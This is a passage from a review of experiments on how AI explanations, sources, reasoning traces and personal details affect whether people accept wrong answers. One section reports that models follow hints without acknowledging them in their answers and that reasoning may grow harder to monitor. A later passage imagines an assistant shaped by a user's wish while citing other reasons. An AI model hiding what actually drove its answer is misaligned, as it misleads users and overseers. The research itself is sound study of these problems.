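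People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start, then work more independently after verifying a reply. They often edited text after pasting it. People who let many errors through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies.

Some people in the second group asked the chatbot a follow-up question about an error, then accepted the error anyway. So the questions that Biswas and Lin counted are a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch.

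These patterns don't show that copying causes overreliance. Someone who is tired or uninterested may copy more and check less. Liu and colleagues also set time limits and made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot, which made careful checking more difficult than it might be at home.

### What a personal detail does to the cost

Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that the earlier train would suit her because she likes to get home before dark. She can confirm this at once, but it has nothing to do with whether her ticket is valid. Checking the ticket conditions still costs her £1 with the link and £6 without it.

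The detail could still change her decision by making the assistant seem more reliable. If it raises her confidence from 80% to 95%, she would expect to lose £1.00 on average by accepting the answer and £1.10 by checking it with the link, so she stops checking. If the assistant is still right only 80% of the time, her average loss rises from £1.40 to £4.00.

The size of that change in confidence is invented. In the film experiment by Feng and colleagues, references to viewing history raised a score that included trust, but nobody measured whether viewers thought the system was more often right. The warm chatbot is a closer parallel, because its friendliness also gave people nothing that would help them check its answers. Its effect on agreement suggests that a pleasant style can make people accept more answers even if they consult other sources about as often. But the chatbot's messages weren't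 personalised, and mentioning a fact about the user may affect people differently from adding an emoji.

Some personal details make an explanation easier to check. If an assistant tells a traveller that her ticket is valid on a particular train because she bought a flexible fare, she may remember that she bought the cheapest fare instead. The personal detail is a reason for the answer, and she is the best person to check it. She would still need the ticket conditions to find out whether flexible fares are valid on that train.

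None of the experiments with mazes, meals, warm chatbots or planted errors tested these possibilities directly, because none varied whether an explanation referred to the user. A direct test would give people the same right and wrong answers with an irrelevant personal detail, with a personal fact that the answer depends on, or with neither. It would then measure how long people spent checking and how many mistakes they caught.

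## Explanations, length and sources in assistants' answers to factual questions

The main experiments on assistants' factual answers vary whether an answer comes with reasons, how long the reasons are and whether there are sources to open. The explanations don't draw on the user's tastes or history. Adding reasons or making them longer made people more confident in an answer and more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. Good sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, especially when the sources were easy to read.

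### Twelve questions that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues asked 308 US adults to answer questions with help from a made-up assistant called Theta. They wrote 32 two-option questions based on children's books of odd facts, then kept the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans (they don't). Others offered a choice, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water (the lungs).

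Each participant answered eight of the questions, and Theta was right on four of them. One of its four right answers came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links and one with both. The four wrong answers were divided the same way. Participants knew that Theta could make mistakes, but not how often. They could open the links but were told not to search the web.

ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked it why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so each answer had a fluent one-paragraph explanation supporting it. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, which was running GPT-4o. The links were real and relevant, and the pages they led to tended to be accurate.

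| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column shows people's average accuracy, giving equal weight to the questions Theta answered correctly and those it answered wrongly. Each question had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. People who got an explanation alone were right on 78.2% of the questions Theta answered correctly and 17.2% of those it answered wrongly, an average of 47.7%.

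Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. That is fair, but shortening it to "explanations cause overreliance" would be misleading. When an answer had no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so people ended up right slightly more often. When the answer already had sources, the increases were 6.5 points for correct answers and 8.7 for wrong ones, so people ended up right slightly less often. Averaged over the two cases, explanations made people agree with answers more but changed their accuracy by only about one point.

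A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about five points for the difference in accuracy between two rows. The 3.2-point gain from an explanation alone could therefore be due to chance, while the 8.1-point gain from sources alone probably isn't.

### What the choice of questions does to the results

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. Most people presumably think that gorillas have denser hair than humans, so a wrong "yes" matches what they believe, but they need a reason to accept a correct "no". An explanation that gorilla hair only looks denser because it is coarser gives them that reason. People needed less persuading to accept the wrong answers, so the acceptance rate for those answers was already higher and had less room to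 rise.

The experiment therefore mostly tests errors that the user would have made anyway. In ordinary use, an assistant's mistakes won't always match the user's misconceptions, and when they don't, explanations might do more harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to questions people know more about.

Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than a good assistant would be on simple facts. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right on 63% of questions with bare answers, 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources would make people more accurate once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Accepting every answer would have made them right 90% of the time, so most of their errors would have come from rejecting correct answers.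 In practice, people would probably learn to accept more answers from an assistant that was usually right.

One of the 12 official answers, that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, is also doubtful. Even when defending it, ChatGPT wrote that the individual components might not really be moving parts. The explanation for "no", which cited six muscles and a lens, is arguably better, but the researchers counted anyone who accepted it as overrelying. One question in 12 is unlikely to change the overall pattern.

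### Equally good reasons for right and wrong answers

Participants also rated each response and could write a follow-up question. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for Theta's correct answers and the second is for its wrong ones.

| Measure | Nothing | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 / 2.81 | 5.52 / 5.51 | 4.45 / 3.90 | 5.99 / 5.44 |
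| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 / 4.92 | 5.26 / 5.47 | 5.50 / 5.43 | 5.83 / 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up | 71.4% / 65.3% | 28.2% / 27.6% | 34.4% / 47.1% | 12.7% / 25.6% |
| Minutes spent | 1.05 / 0.89 | 1.08 / 1.05 | 1.24 / 1.39 | 1.30 / 1.44 |

When no sources were given, people rated the explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right answers (5.51 and 5.52). Most of the film studies rely on this kind of rating, which here would not have shown a designer which explanations were misleading people.

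Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For correct answers without sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71.4% to 28.2%, and it fell almost as much for wrong answers. Having no further questions is a good sign after a film recommendation, but after a wrong answer it means that the user is about to stop looking. Sources also reduced follow-up questions, but less when Theta was wrong, which suggests that some people had noticed a problem.

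It isn't clear whether asking would have helped, because Theta never replied to the follow-up questions. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then answer them again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8.

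In the main experiment, explanations added about two seconds to the time people spent on correct answers and ten seconds on wrong ones. A paragraph of 100 words takes perhaps 25 seconds to read, so people either skimmed or saved time elsewhere, possibly by not writing follow-up questions. These times give no sign that explanations led to much extra checking.

### Sources that few people opened

People opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had sources. People who opened a source made better decisions, mainly when Theta was wrong. They were right on 37.0% of those questions, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% when there were no sources.

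Clicking accounts for just over half of the benefit of sources when the assistant's answer was wrong, if people who clicked would otherwise have done no better than anyone else. The rest is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slow, careful thinking, but people who didn't click spent only 1.08 minutes on a question, hardly more than the average of 1.02 minutes without sources. Their 4.7-point advantage may partly be chance. Some of them may also have learned from the web addresses, which were visible without clicking.

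Even people who opened an accurate source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. An accurate, relevant source may not contain the fact that settles the question. One participant complained, "None of those sources talk about gorillas".

Poor sources may be worse than none, because people who don't open them can't tell that they are poor. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, and trust was lower among people who checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that links and citations also raised trust when they were wrong or made up, in a large experiment with a representative US sample. Both papers report trust rather than whether people accepted wrong answers, so they don't contradict Kim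 and colleagues' finding, but they suggest that the finding depends on the quality of the links.

A source is also more useful if people can understand it quickly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot with citations that led to a window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to judge correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they judged incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or the program code. The paper suggests that the steps and results were easier to use than the code, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

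### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

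So some people did notice the contradictions, and one wrote, "213 isn't two thirds of 430." Kim and colleagues also say that people relied less on answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation, but the evidence for that is weak. People accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers with no explanation, only 3.5 points more than those with contradictory explanations, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't choose where the contradictions occurred, so the three questions that had them may have differed from the others in some other way.

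People still accepted about seven in ten of the answers, which is more striking than the fall, because anyone could have found these mistakes in a few seconds without leaving the page. A quick check doesn't help much if people don't realise there is anything to check. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their users will also lose this clue that an answer is wrong.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

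*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to adding detail to a film explanation. In it, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

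Some answers came with only a statement of the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Others also had a short or long explanation. These are the median lengths in words.

| Model | Statement only | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 34 | 115 |
| PaLM 2 | 9 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 24 | 95 |

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factors were 25 for long versus short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations versus none, meaning the data fitted a real difference that many times better than no difference.

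The extra confidence does not appear to have gone mainly to correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 57% with the statement alone and 54% with long explanations, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, which the explanations didn't convey.

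The scores were so low partly because the researchers varied the confidence expressed in the explanations regardless of the model's actual confidence. An explanation could say "not sure" even when the model had given its answer a high probability. But people did only slightly better, at about 59% to 60%, in a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few words that accurately expressed doubt were more useful than another 80 words of reasons. People's own choices on the multiple-choice questions still did not become more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to correct a wrong answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33%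 of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. That makes the result more worrying, because extra reasons should help people judge an answer if they are good. The extra reasons might help someone who can look up the claims in them, but the people answering the trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

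The experiment doesn't show when detail becomes tiring, because its longest explanations were only about as long as Feng and colleagues' film explanations and the researchers again didn't measure effort. Up to that length, people seem to respond well to detail about both films and facts. This may be why assistants write at length. Steyvers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both note that developers train language models on people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

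### Newer models, with documents to check

Nobody seems to have repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment with a newer model. The nearest recent study is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, extracted details from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found, and 162 people judged whether each detail was correct. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong, using plausible errors they had the model write.

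One group could read the whole article. Another got the three paragraphs that a keyword-based search ranked as most relevant. The third could not see the article but got an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B of why the answer was right.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
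| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers accepted is then (0.3 − accuracy + acceptance) / 0.6. For AI explanations, this is (0.3 − 0.808 + 0.865) / 0.6, or about 60%.

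The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People who got an AI explanation accepted nearly every correct answer but also most of the wrong ones, and were significantly worse at spotting errors than either other group. They also worked fastest, trusted the AI's answers most, and reported less workload than people who read the whole article, so the explanations did very well by the standards of the film studies.

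If acceptance rates stayed the same, AI explanations would lead to more right decisions than the whole article once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time.

Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct and explain its assessment. It was reasonable to give some weight to a second opinion, and people might be warier of an assistant that defends its own answer. However, when instructed to justify a wrong answer, the model sometimes explained why it was wrong instead, and the researchers kept these explanations. People would probably have accepted even more errors if the explanations had always defended the answer.

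The extra acceptance came mainly from complex answers, such as lists of threats to an animal. For simple ones, such as a location, the type of support made little difference. This comparison was made after the main results were known, so it needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because a list takes longer to check, which gives the reader more reason to accept it without checking.

### Explanations with the evidence one click away

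In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the explanation replaced the article. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues let all participants see the evidence and varied only the explanation. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B produced the verdicts and explanations. Some participants read why the system had reached its verdict, others read why it was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

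| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so there is no clear evidence that explanations led to more overreliance here. People in all three groups used far more correct verdicts than wrong ones, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants accepted correct and wrong ones almost equally often.

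Part of the reason may be that the evidence opened on the same page as the claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that opening a document beside the claim was easier than following a link to another website, and that their explanations helped by referring to particular parts of the evidence.

Warren and colleagues did not test what would have happened without the documents, and the two experiments differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two answers to a question they had probably misjudged. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to "do more research", so they could easily avoid a wrong verdict without knowing it was wrong. They also saw how certain the system was. These differences would have made it easier for them to reject bad advice, so the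 difference in results can't all be due to the documents.

The models in these experiments are all much weaker than current assistants. That matters less than it might seem, because the researchers chose in advance which answers would be wrong. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, but it could also defend them more convincingly, which none of these studies measured.

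### Factual and subjective questions

People may also want different support for different questions. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with answers that a system had built from documents it retrieved. They showed people a better and a worse answer to the same question, asked which they trusted more, then asked again after adding explanations to both. There were three kinds of explanation:

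- **Source attribution:** a list of passages supporting the answer.
- **Factual grounding:** links from individual statements to the passages behind them.
- **Information coverage:** a note on whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic.

People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. This is a large improvement, but the explanations were always truthful and amounted to telling people which answer was worse. For example, an answer without sources came with a warning that it had "no traceable origin". An assistant can't give such a warning if it doesn't detect that its answer is wrong.

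Łajewska and Balog report that source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions, and that people largely ignored it for subjective ones. Their counts don't quite support the claim that its effect was strongest, since factual grounding moved people from the worse answer to the better one in 27 cases, compared with 23 for source attribution and 19 for information coverage.

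The contrast between factual and subjective questions comes from participants' written comments. One wrote that without citations, an answer's numbers "can't be verified", while another wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". The researchers call these findings preliminary. They had mostly tested source attribution on factual questions and information coverage on complex or controversial ones, so they couldn't directly compare how sources affected the two kinds of question. Only 21 people took part, and six of them provided 60% of the comparisons.

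The contrast is still plausible because one of the questions was "What do you think is the best Marvel movie?", which a list of sources can't settle.

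## Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments for and against an answer

A user who has no sources to open must judge an answer by what the assistant writes about it. This may be the reasoning a model produced before answering, a summary of that reasoning, or a justification written afterwards. None of the three is guaranteed to show how the assistant reached its answer, though all can read as if they do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared them and found that people were most likely to feel they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read a justification by a different model.

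### What an assistant can show

Many models now write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. Palod and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, for an exam question on the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The trace states a shortcut for integrals of this form, expresses doubt about whether it always works, derives it again and then integrates step by step to get the correct answer, π²/4 − 2.

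A second model, GPT-4o mini, summarised the trace. It kept the shortcut but replaced the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". The summary is much quicker to read, but the reader can no longer check the calculations. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of the original traces.

A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justification from only the question, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. The justification is a tidy derivation, but it can't describe how R1 reached the answer, because V3 never saw R1's trace. If R1's answer had been wrong, the same instruction would have produced an argument for it.

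A mistake in the text is a good reason to doubt the answer if the text faithfully shows the reasoning that produced it, but if another model added the text later as a justification, the mistake may only mean that the justification is poor.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

*Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, both from March 2026, test faithfulness by giving models hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the procedure, which used 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint:

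1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. If it switches to the answer in the hint, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

A hint could be a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B and then gives only scientific reasons, its explanation leaves out the hint, which probably affected the answer.

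*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It checks both the trace and the finished answer for mention of the hint in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

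The hint was acknowledged in about 88% of the traces but only 33% of the finished answers. Someone who read only the answer would usually have seen reasons for it without learning about the hint.

These percentages are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a trace may mention a hint only while checking the final answer, even if the hint didn't influence the reasoning. A trace can also leave out the hint and still describe real steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up over many steps. Each step might then contribute to the answer, but the trace wouldn't show why they all favour it.

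A trace can also contain reasoning that the same model would classify as bad. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers that depended on a clearly illogical step. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed its own work in a separate session, it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. However, it also wrongly flagged steps in 40 of the other 56 questions, which makes the first result less impressive. Qwen 72B, a weaker model, caught 3 of its own 10 confirmed errors.

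According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so future traces may leave out more of the process.

### Five groups judging answers they couldn't check

Palod and colleagues studied how these texts affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves.

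Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each right judgement. People were split into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answers, and the other four each saw one addition: the trace, the summary, the one-sided justification, or a text by V3 with arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct.

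| What came with the answer | Judged correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| For and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

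The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and match the acceptance rates. Those in the main text differ by up to 1.3 points.

Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided justifications raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, much like the explanations without sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. False trust was highest in the group that got no explanation, which conflicts with the introduction's claim that traces and justifications significantly increased it.

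The figures also don't support the abstract's claim that only the for-and-against text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is how much more often people accepted correct answers than wrong ones. The gap was 6 percentage points with the answer alone, 15 with summaries, 16 with one-sided justifications, and 21 with either traces or for-and-against texts. Judgements were equally accurate with traces and for-and-against texts, but people who read traces accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers.

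The better choice therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have made the right decision 72% of the time with traces and 66% of the time with for-and-against texts. R1 is well behind current models, which would probably get far fewer of these problems wrong.

### How much of this could be chance

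Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. Traces could therefore have made people noticeably better or worse at rejecting wrong answers without the difference being detectable in this experiment. The increases in correct answers accepted, for traces and one-sided justifications, are only just larger than this margin, even before allowing for the number of comparisons and for each person making several judgements.

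Palod and colleagues' own significance tests compare every other group with the for-and-against group. They didn't test any of the other explanations against the answer alone, which is the comparison that the abstract's claim about traces and justifications needs. Two of their 12 tests on accuracy and acceptance were significant:

- People who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging it correctly than people who read both sides (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032).
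- People who read a one-sided justification had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).

Traces and summaries did not differ significantly from the for-and-against texts on any of these measures.

Even the two significant results are doubtful, because their intervals look too narrow for the amount of data. For the second result, the published 95% interval runs from 1.11 to 2.70. A simple calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives roughly 0.89 to 2.75, with a p-value of about 0.12. Allowing for several judgements per person would normally widen that interval, yet the published one is narrower. In the paper's simpler comparisons of percentages, the intervals for both results are consistent with no difference.

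Showing people arguments for and against an answer is therefore promising, but it needs a larger trial. The evidence that reasoning traces help people is about as good as the evidence for showing these arguments, although the abstract describes traces as a danger.

### People who knew the answer and people who didn't

Before seeing R1's answer, participants reported whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often they then judged R1's answer correctly.

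| Familiarity | Nothing | Trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did well without any explanation, as expected. The top row contains too few judgements to show that traces or opposing arguments confused them. The paper doesn't give the counts, but its percentages fit 35 judgements for the answer alone, 24 for summaries and between 11 and 13 for each of the others.

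These reconstructed numbers also show that the group with no explanation claimed to know the answer 18% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% for the other groups. This difference must be due to chance, since people were asked before they saw any explanation, and it made the group with no explanation look better. Without the judgements of people who thought they knew the answer, accuracy was about 47% with the answer alone, 55% with summaries, 57% with one-sided justifications, 60% with traces and 60% with for-and-against texts. So explanations seem to have helped people who didn't think they knew the answer, though none raised their accuracy far above the 50% expected from guessing.

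Palod and colleagues recommend the for-and-against text for people who are unsure of their ability. Among people who thought they might solve the problem, accuracy was highest and false trust lowest with this text, but accuracy was only about two points lower with traces. Among people who couldn't solve it, accuracy was slightly higher and false trust slightly lower with traces than with the for-and-against text.

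### The explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, participants who had read an explanation said yes or no when asked whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided justifications, 72% for texts arguing both for and against the answer, 64% for summaries and 57% for traces. The two kinds they most often found helpful came from a model that had no information about how R1 reached its answer, while R1 itself wrote the traces as it worked towards its answer.

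The published percentages are enough to work out these ratings separately for correct and wrong answers.

| | Helpful, when the answer was correct | Helpful, when it was wrong | Wrong answers accepted if helpful | Wrong answers accepted if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 62% | 51% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary | 66% | 62% | 71% | 18% |
| One-sided | 84% | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| For and against | 76% | 69% | 45% | 50% |

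People rated one-sided justifications almost equally helpful for correct and wrong answers. A developer who chose explanations by this rating would pick the kind that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

Surprisingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they were hardly telling them apart. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones.

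A muddled trace may have warned people that R1 was struggling. People found traces unhelpful somewhat more often when the answer was wrong, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. The gap was smaller for summaries, perhaps because GPT-4o mini had turned muddled and clear traces alike into smooth prose. If so, making an explanation easier to read would remove a useful clue. Alternatively, people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer, since they were asked about helpfulness after judging the answer.

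### Film drawbacks and arguments against an answer

Film viewers also preferred one-sided texts in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, so this preference seems to carry over from films to science problems. One-sided texts may have a drawback, however, because people in the science experiment accepted 58% of wrong answers with the one-sided text and 47% with both sides. The film study couldn't detect a similar drawback, since nobody watched the films to find out whether the warnings were useful.

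A film's drawback differs from an argument against an answer. *Inglourious Basterds* contains graphic violence, and it can also have a superb cast. The pros and cons in a film explanation can both be true, so the viewer only has to decide how much she minds violence. An exam answer is either right or wrong, so one of the two arguments must reach a wrong conclusion, and the reader has to work out which.

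This is hard when the objections are vague. In the integral example, V3's case against the correct answer lists mistakes somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. It doesn't identify any mistake in R1's answer, because there isn't one. A reader who knows calculus could see that the objections don't apply, but a reader who doesn't may become less confident. That could be why people accepted fewer correct answers when shown both sides than when shown the one-sided text (68% against 74%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

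The for-and-against text could also be twice as long as the one-sided justification, because V3 allowed 250 words for each side and 250 words for the whole justification. Palod and colleagues don't report reading times or ratings of effort, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people found the longer text tiring. They did call it helpful more often than the summary, which also had a limit of 250 words.

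The explanations in both experiments ended with the negative part, which put some of the film viewers off. The same effect could have made people reject more answers in the science experiment, whatever the quality of the arguments. Reversing the order for half the participants would be an easy way to test this.

### Whether a film explanation needs to be faithful

A film viewer has less need for a faithful explanation because she is the best judge of her own taste. If a service recommends a thriller "because you liked *Gone Girl*", she can consider whether she wants to see something similar, even if the service chose the film for another reason. This may partly explain why studies of film explanations, such as the one by Manderlier and colleagues, have found so little demand for faithfulness.

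Faithfulness starts to matter when the viewer wants to change what the service recommends. If she removes *Gone Girl* from her history and still gets thrillers, the explanation has misled her about what to change. Faithfulness also matters if the service is promoting a film for commercial reasons. The comparison with *Gone Girl* might still be fair, but she would probably be more sceptical of it if she knew why the film was recommended.

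A persuasive explanation can also sway people who are the authority on something. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. In one phase, they had a crucial piece of information, "Personality Fit", and were told that the AI lacked it.

| Agreement with the AI | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
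|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| With the extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

People were more willing to overrule the AI when they had information it lacked, but seeing its reasoning cancelled part of that effect. Reasoning increased agreement with the AI by about four points when people had this information, and by only one or two points when they didn't. Brief and extensive reasoning had almost the same effect, whereas longer explanations made people more confident in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Similarly, a good explanation of why a three-hour film suits her might persuade a viewer to watch it even when she knows she is too tired.

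If an assistant remembers its user, a personal fact can also work like the hints in the faithfulness tests. Suppose a woman has told an assistant that she really wants a particular car, and later asks whether that model is reliable. Her earlier remark might make the assistant more likely to say yes, even though its explanation leaves the remark out and cites only repair records. The assistant could also suggest a personal influence that didn't exist, by mentioning her long commute when the answer would have been the same without it.

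She knows best what she wants from a car, but not whether it will break down. To judge the answer, it would help her to know whether the assistant would have given the same answer to someone who hadn't already chosen the car. She can't count on a trace, a summary or a justification to reveal this. A better check would be to ask the question again in a chat with no access to her history and compare the answers, as in the first two steps of the hint test.

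## Explanations fitted to the individual outside entertainment

Movie explanations mostly use viewing history or stated tastes, but an assistant that stores months of conversations can use much more. It can fit an explanation to the user's personality and background, to how she has handled its earlier advice, or to facts about her life and opinions. Experiments suggest that personality is a weak guide to which explanations will help her, and that how she has handled earlier advice is a better one. Explanations that use facts about her life and opinions can change her decision without helping her judge whether the advice is good.

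### Personality and background

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues studied whether people's characteristics predict how they respond to explanations. They asked 149 people to spend 20 minutes checking an AI system that labelled online comments as toxic or not. For each comment, the system highlighted the ten words that mattered most to its label and gave each a weight.

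The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They tested whether these eight characteristics predicted engagement with the explanations, trust in the system, how well people thought they understood it and how well they did on a test about it.

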